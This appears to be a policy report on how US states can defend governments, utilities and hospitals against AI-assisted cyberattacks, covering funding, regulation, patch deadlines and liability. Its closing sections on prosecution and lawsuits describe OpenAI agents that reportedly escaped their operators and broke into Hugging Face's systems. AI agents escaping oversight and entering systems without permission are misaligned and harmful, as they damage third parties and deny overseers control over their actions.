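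Guard units can send skilled people quickly, without the state paying them all year. But most members are part-timers, and some have civilian jobs in cybersecurity, so a call-up during a large attack might take a defender away from a hospital that is also under attack. The unit also won't know the network it is sent to protect, so a state should agree on access, confidentiality and liability with its cities before an emergency. Pierson notes that states are also trying volunteer cyber corps and security centres run partly by students. These are cheap and train future staff, but volunteers can't be expected to watch a network every night.

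In a **whole-of-state programme**, the state provides cyber services to local governments, schools and other bodies outside the state government. About a fifth of state security chiefs surveyed in 2026 said their states were moving towards this approach, according to Deloitte's *State CISOs Report Lower Confidence Across the Public Sector Cyber Ecosystem* (2026). Since 2022, for example, New York has offered counties software that detects intruders on their machines.

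The main advantage of a shared monitoring desk is cost. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least five full-time employees once leave and sickness are included. If each employee costs $100,000 a year, a county would pay $500,000 to have a single analyst on duty. Twenty counties sharing a desk with three analysts on duty would need 15 employees, at a total cost of $1.5 million, or $75,000 per county. Each county would get better cover for less than a sixth of the price, unless all of them were attacked at once.

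Tennessee has published some of the few figures on results. Its programme has engaged more than 1,500 organisations, and over 680 of them became eligible for cybersecurity grants, according to testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Organisations that took part consistently for three years improved their overall cybersecurity maturity by 19.2%. This evidence is encouraging but weak. The state reported these results itself, the underlying national review is a self-assessment questionnaire, and organisations that stay for three years are probably more motivated than the rest. The maturity score also measures whether an organisation has certain practices, not how often attackers get in.

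Some counties object to shared services because they do not want the state to have access to their networks. A state tool that can reach every county is also a very attractive target. Criminals used the Texas towns' shared provider to attack them. The state therefore has to protect a shared tool better than the tools it replaces.

Of the three arrangements, shared services probably help most against AI-assisted attacks, because they reach small government bodies that cannot monitor their own networks or patch quickly. A command or a Guard unit is most useful after someone has noticed an attack.

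### What state security chiefs say

Every two years NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, and Deloitte survey the officials responsible for state cybersecurity. In the *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study*, 22% of respondents were "extremely" or "very" confident that they could secure public data, down from 48% in 2022. The 22% is only about 11 people, but the sample included security chiefs from all 50 states and two territories, so few possible respondents are missing.

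The 22% comes from the study itself, but Deloitte's press release gives 26% for confidence that state information assets are protected from cyber threats. Jenkins reports the same 26% as confidence against threats that start in local governments and public colleges, down from 59%. Deloitte may have mixed up the two questions, since the release compares its 26% with the same 48% from 2022.

Deloitte and NASCIO published the results on 27 April, less than three weeks after Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview, so most respondents had probably answered before they heard of it. Confidence can also fall without security getting worse. A security chief who has just learned how exposed the state is may be less confident but better prepared than one who has never checked.

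The respondents worried even more about local governments and public higher education. The share who were "not very confident" in them rose from 35% in 2022 to 63%. These bodies share data and systems with the state, so an intruder in a county network may be able to reach state records. The respondents' biggest challenges were ageing technology and more sophisticated threats, followed by inadequate budgets, according to a Smart Cities Dive brief on the survey.

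Forty-nine percent of the chiefs named measuring the effectiveness of their work as a top priority for 2026, up from 15% in 2022. Legislators who must choose between funding security and funding schools will want such measurements, for example how long agencies take to install a critical patch, but few states can provide them yet.

### The money

The largest dedicated source of federal money is the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in 2021 with $1 billion over four years. States had to pass at least 80% of the money to local governments. That minimum, $800 million, averages less than $9,000 over the four years for each of the country's roughly 90,000 local governments. Many of these are tiny districts with few computers, and states often spent the money on shared services instead of dividing it, but the total was still too small to rebuild local IT.

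The grant programme's original funding covered the financial years 2022 to 2025. In November 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the programme, but its long-term funding was still uncertain in August 2026, according to the Governor of California. StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) reported that technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still urging Congress to reauthorise it in November. A state that used a grant to buy three years of monitoring software now has to find the money for the fourth year.

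CISA, which helps states with scans, advice and incident response, has also shrunk. In a June letter to governors, Warner (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, wrote that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce since January 2025. According to the Governor of California, the administration's 2027 budget proposal would also cut the agency's funding by $707 million, or about 30%. Congress will decide whether to make that cut. Warner and the governor are both critics of the administration, but Pierson described a staff cut of the same size in July 2025.

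Federal funding for MS-ISAC, the national threat-sharing centre for state and local governments, ended in late 2025. The centre had given about 19,000 public bodies warnings, monitoring and help with incidents at no direct cost. Nearly 300 organisations had joined through Tennessee's programme to get these federally funded services. The centre is now moving to paid membership, and Warner wrote that the federal government has also forbidden grant recipients to spend their federal money on the fees. California pays for its own public bodies to belong, but small towns in states that do not pay may drop out. Each departure hurts the remaining members, because the centre can only warn them about attacks that somebody reports to it.

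States are not making up the difference. Security budgets are mostly flat or falling, and 16% of the security chiefs in the NASCIO survey reported cuts, up from none in 2024. Pierson examined 27 cybersecurity bills and resolutions that 11 states adopted in 2025 and found that only about 11% included funding. The total was $38 million, of which $36 million went to schools and universities. Spending is uneven, and Texas's $135 million for its Cyber Command is more than three times that total.

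In a September 2026 report, NASCIO and the contractor GDIT asked for more money, staff and federal support to protect water, energy and health care, according to *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat* (Jones, 2026). StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026) adds that state officials complained that funding is unreliable and that smaller jurisdictions have fewer resources. GDIT sells technology services to governments and would benefit from larger budgets, but the complaints match what the security chiefs said in the spring.

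### Should states own preparedness?

In a March 2025 executive order, President Trump argued that preparedness is "most effectively owned and managed at the state, local, and even individual levels". There is a good case for this, since a state knows which of its systems people cannot do without, and its staff have to change the passwords and install the patches. Residents can hold a governor responsible for a failed benefits system more easily than they can a federal agency. States can also learn from each other's experiments. Governors' cyber advisers from more than 40 states and territories met in August partly to do that (Beauregard, 2026, *NGA Convenes Governors’ Cybersecurity Advisors Annual Institute to Shape Cyber Defense*, National Governors Association).

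Temporary federal grants can even weaken this ownership. If the federal government pays for a tool, a state legislature may never decide whether it is worth keeping, and the service ends when the grant runs out.

The objection is mostly about money and scale. Some attackers work for foreign governments, and a town of 2,000 people cannot raise enough in property tax to match them. Much of the benefit of a town's security spending also goes to others, because attackers can use an insecure town to reach county and state systems. A town that considers only its own benefit will therefore tend to spend too little. Spanberger, who has ordered more preparation than most governors, argues that states cannot manage these risks alone, according to SC Media's *Virginia governor orders new cybersecurity plan to address artificial intelligence risks*.

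The order is right to leave the daily work to the states, because nobody in Washington can keep Nevada's backups safe from Nevada's own administrator accounts. But the federal government handed over responsibility while reducing the help that made the work affordable, and its ban on using grants for MS-ISAC fees limited how states could spend what was left. One national warning service costs far less than fifty state services, and it can detect patterns of attacks that no single state would recognise.

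Even without new federal money, most counties can adopt security keys, close administrator pages that are exposed to the internet, and keep one backup that nobody can delete. Round-the-clock monitoring is too much for most counties to provide on their own, so a legislature with a small amount to spend would probably do best to buy a single monitoring service for all of them.

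## Rules for utilities, hospitals and other critical services

States rarely run local power companies or hospitals, but can often order them to protect their systems. States decide what a power company may charge for local delivery, which hospitals may open and which insurers may sell policies, and they can attach security requirements to those decisions. Their authority varies by sector and depends partly on who owns the operator.

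| Sector | Federal role | State role | Operators a state rule may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Security standards for the high-voltage grid | Utility commission oversees local distribution and sets rates | City-owned utilities and cooperatives, in many states |
| Drinking water | Sets national law | Most states enforce that law and can add to it | Small systems, if the rule has a size threshold |
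| Hospitals | Privacy law and Medicare conditions | Licenses hospitals | Billing companies and other suppliers |
| Insurance | Limited | Licenses and examines insurers | Health plans that employers fund themselves |
| Banking | Supervises national banks | Charters and examines state banks | National banks |

### Where states already have power

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body that federal regulators oversee, sets mandatory security standards for the high-voltage grid. State commissions oversee the local lines that carry power from there to homes and businesses. In the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Report on the Evaluation of Cybersecurity* (2025), staff found a gap in the regulation of cyber risk on these local networks. Dominion, Virginia's largest power company, acknowledged that its local network is less regulated.

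NERC recently extended its rules to smaller solar farms and similar plants, lowering the threshold from 75 megavolt-amperes to 20. Owners of the newly covered sites had until May 2026 to register. States remain responsible for rooftop panels and other small generators. The Federal Power Act also lets a state add its own rules for safe and reliable service, as long as they are consistent with NERC's standards.

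A utility commission influences companies mainly through its control over prices. Virginia's constitution makes its commission responsible for regulating the rates and services of gas and electric companies, according to the Virginia Administrative Code's *Agency 5. State Corporation Commission*. But many commissions have little power over city-owned utilities and cooperatives, whose own boards set their rates.

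A commission can also address risks from a utility's customers. In July 2024 a fault on a Virginia power line caused data centres using 1,551 megawatts to switch to their own generators at once, which raised voltages at several substations. The incident was not an attack, but the FBI told the Virginia working group that an adversary might use compromised data centres to cause outages. The Virginia State Corporation Commission staff recommended that each utility write a plan for such emergencies and report every year on how well it works.

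The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has delegated enforcement of the Safe Drinking Water Act to every state except Wyoming. Utility commissions usually regulate private water companies, but most Americans get their water from cities and local districts. To set a security rule for all these water systems, a state will normally have to act through its health or environment department or pass a new statute.

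States license hospitals and insurers directly. They share authority over banks with the federal government, since a bank can choose a state or a national charter. In Virginia, a single commission has authority over utilities, insurance and state-chartered financial institutions, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Information Security*. The commission's insurance security rule, set out in the Virginia Register of Regulations' *Insurance Data Security Risk Assessment and Reporting*, took effect in June 2021.

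### From text to inspection in New York

New York's financial cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500, shows how a general rule can address risks from new AI models without a new law. Since 2017 it has applied to state-chartered banks, insurers and other companies licensed by the Department of Financial Services, which will also house the state's frontier AI office. A company must assess its risks, appoint a chief information security officer, test its systems, and fix weaknesses promptly, giving priority to the most dangerous. It must report an incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. Each April, its top executive and its security chief must certify that it materially complied during the previous year or state where it did not.

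The regulation does not set a number of days for patching. On 21 May 2026 the department sent security chiefs a letter about frontier models, along with wider guidance on periods of heightened threat. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) reports that the department advised companies to update their risk assessments, shorten their patching timelines, press important suppliers to fix flaws, have people check AI-written code before it goes into service, and make sure their monitoring can catch a fast attack.

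The guidance creates no new legal requirements, and some of its advice goes beyond the regulation's minimum. But Davis Wright Tremaine expects examiners to ask what each company did in response. For example, an examiner could ask a bank that installs critical patches within 30 days whether it reconsidered that schedule after the letter, and on what evidence. If the bank's risk assessment ignores that attackers now write exploits faster, the examiner can question whether the assessment meets the binding regulation.

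The department has imposed penalties for basic failures. In August 2025, Healthplex, which administers dental insurance, agreed to pay $2 million after a phishing attack on an employee's email account. The department found that the account lacked multi-factor authentication and that Healthplex had waited more than four months to report the attack.

Under a rule of this kind, the department can quickly change what it expects by sending a letter. But a company may not know whether it is acting fast enough until an examiner tells it.

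New York set cybersecurity rules for finance and health care before turning to water, according to The Record. The state's hospital rule, adopted in October 2024, has applied in full since October 2025. General hospitals must appoint a security chief, assess their risks every year, prepare for incidents, and require multi-factor authentication for anyone connecting to their networks from outside. They must notify the Health Department within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred.

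The newer rules for water and utilities are more specific. Copeland, Spencer and Ryan (2026), in *New York’s New Water Systems and Public Utilities Cybersecurity Regulations*, set out the main duties:

| | Drinking water | Wastewater | Regulated utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Community systems serving more than 3,300 people | Discharge permit holders; most controls apply to publicly owned plants | Electric, gas, steam and water companies, with exceptions |
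| Incident report | 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Main duties begin | 1 January 2027 | 11 March 2027 | 1 June 2027, with 180 days to comply |
| Outside check | Reports to the Health Department | Annual certification | Annual certification, yearly outside audit and state audits on request |

Drinking-water systems serving more than 50,000 people must also log their network activity and put a qualified person in charge of security. That person reports to the system's governing body every year but certifies the programme to the state only every five years.

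Two provisions of the drinking-water rule are poorly suited to AI-assisted attacks. A water system must report a vulnerability within 48 hours of identifying it but has 120 days to "begin or complete" a remedy. Read literally, the rule would let a system start work on day 119, when attackers may have had an exploit for months. The reporting duty could also discourage systems from looking for flaws. If an AI scan flagged 300 possible flaws, a cautious manager might think the system had to send the state 300 reports. The Health Department could solve the reporting problem by asking for immediate reports only on confirmed flaws that outsiders can reach, and a monthly total for the rest.

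### Model standards for local electricity

The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC) has written model cybersecurity standards that states can use instead of writing their own from scratch. The federal Energy Department paid for the work. The standards cover local electricity distribution networks and the distributed energy resources connected to them, such as solar panels and batteries. According to AFCEA, a defence technology association, they start with an inventory of critical computers and control equipment, ranked by how essential each item is to delivering power. They also make a named senior official accountable for security. The standards overlap with those of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), so a company that already follows NERC's has less to do.

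NARUC cannot impose the standards. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Baselines for Electric Distribution Systems and DER and Guidance* describes them as resources for commissions, utilities and operators. Its interim guidance suggests applying the most important measures to the most important equipment first. The department hopes common standards will prevent a patchwork of state requirements.

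A commission can make the standards binding by order. In July 2025, Virginia's commission staff proposed that each utility write its own minimum security standards, based on the NARUC baselines and a technical guide for small generators. Each utility would have to test its measures, have them audited and publish its standards on its website. A rural utility and a large one could adopt different measures, but each company would also write the rules for its own inspection, as under the frontier AI laws, so the commission would need to reject standards that were too weak.

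NARUC has begun to respond to AI. Its *Current List of Resolutions* includes two from 11 November 2026. One is on improving water utilities' cybersecurity, and the other commends efforts to develop governance frameworks for AI in utility operations. The second is more about utilities' use of AI than attackers' use of it, and neither resolution binds state commissions.

### The federal water memorandum

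In March 2023 the EPA tried to add cyber checks to the sanitary surveys that states already carried out. State officials visit community water systems every three to five years for these surveys, which cover the water source, treatment, pumps, controls and management. The EPA issued a memorandum that interpreted its existing rules to include the security of any computerised controls. If inspectors found a serious weakness, the state would have to make the water system correct it.

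Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court the next month, and two national water associations joined the case. They argued that the EPA had created a new duty without the public notice and comment period that federal law requires. They also said Congress had chosen a different approach in 2018, when it told systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their own risks. The memorandum would have covered smaller systems too, and would have had state inspectors assess the risks, though they knew far more about water treatment than about cybersecurity.

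The court suspended the memorandum in July 2023, and the EPA withdrew it in October. No court made a final ruling on whether the EPA could require the same checks through a proper rulemaking. The states' case was mostly about procedure and federal authority, so it did not limit what a state may require under its own law.

The 2018 law still requires systems above the threshold to review their risk assessments and emergency plans, including the parts on cyber threats, every five years and certify to the EPA that they have done so. They do not send the EPA the assessment, so a poor one can go unnoticed until an inspector asks for it. Pierson reports that 70% of the systems the EPA had inspected since 2023 were violating these requirements. The EPA may have chosen systems it already suspected, so the national rate could be lower.

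Some states, including New York and Indiana, have since acted on their own. Indiana requires water and wastewater utilities to certify that they have assessed their vulnerabilities every year and have either fixed the known ones or written a plan to do so. They must also name a contact for cyber incidents each year, which costs almost nothing and saves time in an emergency. The Utah Legislative Auditor General concluded in *A Performance Audit of Drinking Water Cybersecurity* (2026) that the state's drinking-water systems could do more to prioritise security and adopt good practices.

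### A patch deadline for utilities, worked through

If a state commission ordered the utilities it regulates to fix actively exploited flaws within days of CISA adding them to its public catalogue, the commission would not have to decide for itself which flaws are dangerous. NERC's patching standard for the more important control systems on the high-voltage grid allows much more time. A company must check for new patches at least every 35 days, and then has another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a plan for reducing the risk. A patch could therefore wait 70 days without the company breaking the standard.

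A single deadline for everything would be dangerous, because some equipment runs a physical process. The order could divide a utility's systems like this:

| Equipment | Within 3 days | Patch installed |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that face the internet | Patch or disconnect | 3 days |
| Other office computers | Normal monitoring | 7 days |
| Control equipment that can restart safely | Block outside connections | 30 days, after testing |
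| Control equipment that cannot restart safely | Block outside connections and watch for changes | Next planned shutdown |

Suppose CISA lists a flaw on 1 March, when a patch is already available. The flaw affects a utility's two remote-access servers, 60 office computers and 30 substation controllers, ten of which the utility cannot restart without cutting off customers. The utility patches the servers by 4 March and the office computers by 8 March. It blocks outside connections to all 30 controllers by 4 March, patches 20 of them by 31 March, and leaves the other ten unpatched until planned maintenance in September. Those ten have the flaw for six months, but an attacker must get past the block to exploit it.

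**Equipment that runs continuously.** A controller may run a pump or a protective switch day and night, so the utility can't easily restart it to install an update. If the utility has a backup, it can update one device while the other runs. Otherwise, the order should let a named executive approve a delay in a written document that gives a repair date and describes the temporary protection. Some old devices will never get a patch because the manufacturer no longer supports them. The utility would have to keep these isolated and give the commission a replacement date. Hospitals have a similar problem with scanners and infusion pumps, which often depend on patches from the manufacturer.

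**Safety testing.** A failed update can cause the harm the order is meant to prevent. The FBI has warned that a loss of water pressure could let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). Utilities should first install the patch on a spare device of the same model and check that alarms and emergency shut-offs still work. They also need a clean copy of the controller's program and staff who can run the equipment by hand if the update fails.

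The deadline for installing a patch should start only when the patch is available. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, told S&P Global (2026) that patches need to arrive as quickly as AI models find flaws. Until a patch is available, the order can require the utility to disconnect or isolate the affected system within three days.

Customers normally pay for a utility's security spending through their bills if the state utility commission finds that the spending was prudent. If a utility with 500,000 customers spent an extra $6 million a year on staff and testing, each customer would pay an average of $12 more a year, or $1 a month. When commissions set rates, they weigh customers' need for safe, reliable service at a reasonable price against the utility's financial health, according to a draft resolution from the National Association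 of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC).

Customers pay more than the purchase price of new equipment, because the company also earns a return on the investment. Suppose the same utility buys $20 million of controllers that will last ten years, and the commission allows a 9% return. Ignoring taxes, customers pay $2 million for depreciation and $1.8 million for the return in the first year, a total of $7.60 each. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued in 1962 that this kind of regulation encourages companies to invest too much in equipment. A commission should therefore ask whether isolating or updating an old controller would work nearly as well as replacing it.

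Rates usually stay fixed until the next full review, so a utility that hires people now may have to cover the cost itself for a year or two. A commission can allow a separate charge that changes with actual spending, but this weakens the utility's incentive to economise. The commission should keep fines out of customers' bills and let utilities file technical details confidentially.

To check compliance, commission staff could compare the utility's equipment inventory with the CISA catalogue, then ask for records showing that the patches for a few of the flaws were installed. They could also scan the utility's public internet addresses for outdated software.

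**Small systems.** The order would be hardest for utilities without staff to carry it out. Small water utilities typically have one to three technical employees covering several roles, according to MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026). Hiring a security specialist for $100,000 a year would cost a system with 1,000 customers $100 per customer a year. A travelling technician who costs $120,000 a year and makes 200 one-day visits would cost that system $600 per visit, or 60 cents per customer.

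But a technician who comes once a year can't meet a three-day deadline. A small system would also need a remote service that warns its operator about urgent flaws and says what to disconnect. Disconnection could count as compliance under the order until the technician arrives, as long as staff know how to run the plant by hand. Most small water systems belong to towns or districts outside the commission's authority, so the legislature would have to extend the duty to them and decide who pays for the service.

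The attacks on water systems in summer 2026 show that a patch deadline would not address every risk. On 26 and 27 July, attackers hit more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota and forced one treatment plant offline for a few hours. Mondaq reports that utilities in at least seven states told the FBI of incidents after 27 July. The attackers reached industrial controllers through the internet, then changed addresses and passwords so that operators lost control of their equipment. Two groups linked to Iran claimed the Minnesota attack, but the FBI and EPA did not name a culprit in their public warning.

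CISA had already warned that Iranian-affiliated attackers were exploiting controllers that appeared to have default passwords or poor network separation. Patches would not fix those weaknesses, and nothing in Mondaq's account suggests that the attackers needed AI. A good order would therefore also require utilities to take controllers off the public internet, change default passwords and keep a clean backup. Even a very small system can usually do this with a few hours of help.

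### Whether mandates reduce attacks

There is little good evidence on whether these rules work. New York's water and utility rules are too new to have produced any. The state's cybersecurity rule for financial companies has applied for much longer, but counting incidents would be misleading. Companies that must report attacks will disclose some they once kept quiet, and better monitoring will detect intrusions that once went unnoticed. A useful study would compare similar companies that are and are not covered by the rule, and measure something harder to hide, such as days of lost service.

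The evidence that rules change behaviour is somewhat better. Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for security weaknesses, found in 2024 that federal agencies were more likely than other organisations to fix flaws in CISA's catalogue by the deadline, which is binding for those agencies but not for most others. But federal agencies differ from small utilities in money and staff, so the comparison cannot show how a water district would respond to the same deadlines.

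Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that a related kind of law, state breach-notification laws, reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average. Those laws did not tell companies how to secure their networks.

Most of the water systems the EPA inspected had not properly completed the assessments and plans the law required, which suggests that mandates can fail without money or regular checks. Repairing a network is harder than writing a plan, and Pierson expects local operators to struggle with new state rules too unless legislatures also pay for staff and upgrades.

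Voluntary help avoids that problem, but it has so far reached few operators. The Water Watch Center, a partnership between the National Rural Water Association and the hacker group DEF CON Franklin, pays security companies to monitor rural water systems, at no charge to the utilities. By November it was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*), and more than 100 systems had contacted it since August (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). A former White House cyber official told a conference that the country has about 100,000 water districts. If so, about one in a thousand had contacted the centre.

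Texas has gone further by offering to help with repairs. Its Project Watershed 250, launched with the White House on 31 August, gives participating water utilities free assessments, defensive tools and help fixing the problems they find, MeriTalk reports. Public power utilities can apply to a federally funded programme that evaluates their security and awards gold, platinum or diamond status. Both programmes are voluntary, and the managers who give security the least attention are probably the least likely to apply.

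The water industry is open to some mandates. The American Water Works Association (AWWA 2026) supports national minimum requirements but warns against applying the same rules to systems of every size. NAWC, which represents private water companies, says that uneven preparation and the lack of national standards leave too many communities vulnerable. Its members have already invested heavily in security, so a common standard would cost them less than it would cost a neglected town system.

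A binding deadline is the better choice for large electric companies and hospitals, because they have staff to meet it and regulators who can inspect them. Small water systems should first get grants and technical help, along with a short list of requirements covering exposed controllers, default passwords and backups. New York has combined rules with money, but has offered far more for health care than for water security. Its 2023 budget offered $500 million for technology upgrades at health care facilities, while ECOS, an association of state environmental agencies, puts the state's water security grants at $2.5 million. At the $50,000 offered for an assessment, the water grants would pay for 50 assessments and leave nothing for repairs.

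## Prosecution, lawsuits and liability

A state can respond to an AI-enabled intrusion without passing an AI statute. Its computer-crime law covers the attacker, its data-security law covers the organisation that failed to keep the attacker out, and its consumer and injury laws may cover the company that developed the model. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took this view of his powers when discussing ChatGPT's effect on children, saying that "all consumer protection laws apply, all criminal laws apply" (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). In November 2026 he used consumer protection law to sue OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

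| Law | Whom it reaches | What the state must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crime | The attacker | Knowing access without permission | Catching the attacker, or finding a person who knew |
| Reasonable security | The breached organisation | Precautions that fell short | Often covers only businesses and personal data |
| Negligence and product liability | The developer | Carelessness or a defect that caused harm | A criminal made the final choice |
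| Unfair or deceptive practices | The developer or the breached organisation | Unfair conduct or a misleading statement | Vague safety claims are hard to disprove |

### Charging the attacker

Most state computer-crime laws punish people who knowingly get into a computer without permission. Under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, the more serious offences carry up to three years in prison and usually require a further act, such as copying data or interrupting a service. In Texas, breaking into a government computer is a felony even if the intruder takes nothing.

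Attackers who use an AI agent have no obvious defence. California's act also covers anyone who knowingly causes the access, so a criminal who gives ARTEX a list of county servers is as guilty as one who types each command. The act treats a break-in from another state as happening in both states, so California can charge a hacker working from Ohio. The act is much less useful against a hacker in a country that refuses to extradite him.

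Criminal law is hard to apply when an AI agent breaks into a computer system and nobody intended it to. An AI agent is not a legal person and can't commit a crime. A company can, but prosecutors normally have to show that someone who worked there had the required knowledge. Staff who believed their agents could not reach the internet were at most careless, which is not enough under a law that requires a person to act "knowingly".

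Any such case is therefore likely to depend on what the staff knew. The California Attorney General's civil complaint against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. A prosecutor could argue that employees who ignored the signs knew the agents had escaped, but there is probably no crime if they missed them.

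A legislature could fill this gap with a lesser offence of recklessly operating an agent that breaks into someone else's system. Prosecutors would have to prove that the operator knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. The offence would need an exception for authorised security tests, or it might deter the people who test hospital and county systems for flaws.

### What a breached organisation owes

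Many states require businesses to protect residents' personal information with "reasonable" security. New York's attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each violation. In California, residents can also sue some businesses for roughly $100 to $800 each after a breach, without proving a loss. If 50,000 people joined such a case, the business could owe between $5 million and $40 million.

An attorney general can usually demand documents and testimony before deciding whether to sue, and doesn't have to find a resident who lost money. Many cases end in a settlement that combines a payment with required security measures. In March 2017 the credit bureau Equifax told its staff to install a critical patch within 48 hours, but they missed a vulnerable system. Attackers began taking data in May and eventually obtained records on about 147 million people. Two years later Equifax agreed to pay at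 least $575 million to settle with federal agencies and most states, including $175 million to the states.

These duties often exclude public bodies and, like breach-notification laws, protect data more than services. Immunity rules also often protect a county from residents' lawsuits. The attorney general can act more freely against the county's software supplier or billing company than against the county itself.

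Faster attacks can raise the standard of reasonable care without a new law, because what is reasonable depends on the danger. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the federal judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is due when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a billing company could patch in 3 days instead of 30 for an extra $60,000 a year, and that a breach would cost $4 million. If faster patching cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 3% to 2%, it saves an expected $40,000, and the company can reasonably decline. If AI raises those chances to 8% and 4%, the expected saving is $160,000, and the 30-day schedule looks careless.

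A company can only partly defend itself by showing that its competitors took the same precautions. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most owners did not yet supply them. A commentary in the National Law Review argues that AI has already changed what reasonable security means, citing an extortion attack that took under 72 hours instead of weeks. The commentary does not bind courts, and a court would judge a company by what it could have known at the time. But a company that still patched every 30 days after the FBI's ARTEX alert would find that schedule harder to defend than one that did so in 2024.

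### Safe harbours

Some states limit lawsuits against companies that follow a recognised security standard. Ohio's law, in force since 2018, gives a business a defence to negligence and similar claims over a data breach if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a framework such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The defence does not cover claims for breach of contract.

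Texas passed a narrower law in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. A firm that qualifies can't be made to pay punitive damages, but it still has to compensate the people it harmed, and the attorney general keeps the same powers. To qualify, a firm with fewer than 20 employees needs only simple measures such as password rules and staff training, while one with 100 or more must follow a full cybersecurity framework.

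Both laws reward preparation, but the frameworks change slowly, and Ohio gives businesses a year to comply with a revised one. Most frameworks also set no fixed deadline for patching, so a company might claim the defence even if its patching schedule now lets attackers easily exploit flaws before they are fixed. Ohio's law does require a programme designed to protect against "anticipated" threats, and a plaintiff could argue that these now include AI-assisted attacks. A legislature could settle the argument by making the defence depend on fixing the flaws listed in CISA's public catalogue by a deadline.

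Nebraska requires much less. Its 2025 law protects private organisations from class actions over cyber incidents unless they were grossly negligent, and Pierson concludes that it weakened accountability for data breaches. A company can be quite careless without being grossly negligent, so the law gives it little reason to improve. Texas's approach is better because victims still get compensation.

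### Claims against a developer

To win a negligence claim, a county must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, acted carelessly and caused a loss that the law compensates. If a criminal did the hacking, the developer will argue that the criminal's choice broke the chain of causation. Courts often reject that defence when the risk of such a crime is what made the conduct careless. A developer that rates its own model "Critical" for cyber would struggle to argue that hacking was unforeseeable.

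The county may have more trouble showing that this model made a difference. ARTEX's users mostly chose cheap Chinese models, so a developer can argue that the attacker would have used one of those instead. The county may not know which model the attacker used. The developer has the logs, and the county might get them only after it sues, when each side must hand over relevant documents.

Whether a victim can recover money also depends on the type of loss. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover lost income from the gas company, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. The same rule could prevent a county from recovering what it spent on overtime and outside specialists after a cyberattack.

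Under product liability, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. Plaintiffs who claim defective design often point to a safer alternative, such as a classifier that blocks requests for exploits. They can also claim that the maker failed to warn of dangers. Developers argue that software is a service or a form of speech, not a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design claims over the chatbot app Character.AI proceed. Product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage, so a patient harmed by a hospital shutdown would have a better case than a county seeking repair costs.

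OpenAI already faces such claims over what ChatGPT users did. In her *Complaint* (2026), Jane Doe, whose stalker used ChatGPT, sues OpenAI for negligence, product liability and "negligent entrustment", which means giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. She says OpenAI knew the man was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. A county could use the same theory against a developer that kept serving an account its own monitors had flagged for hacking.

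Attorneys general can avoid some of these problems by suing over unfair or deceptive practices. They do not normally have to trace one victim's loss to one model, but a deception claim requires a statement likely to mislead people. A company's assurance that staff monitor every test is specific enough to check, but "We take security seriously" is too vague. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users, combining deceptive-practice claims with negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026).

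### The suits over Hugging Face

Hugging Face itself did not sue. Its chief executive said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, a Romanian account of Politico's reporting. Other victims may also choose not to sue, particularly if they depend on AI companies for models or funding.

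The first to go to court was an outside group, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST). It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff sue over a business practice that breaks another law, here the computer-crime act. It alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running out of control (Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). What OpenAI knew is important even in this civil case because the claim relies on that act.

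The AI safety group LASST is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, seeking an order that would bar OpenAI's agents from entering other organisations' systems without permission. LASST was not a victim of the attack, but says it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the theory is plausible, though OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

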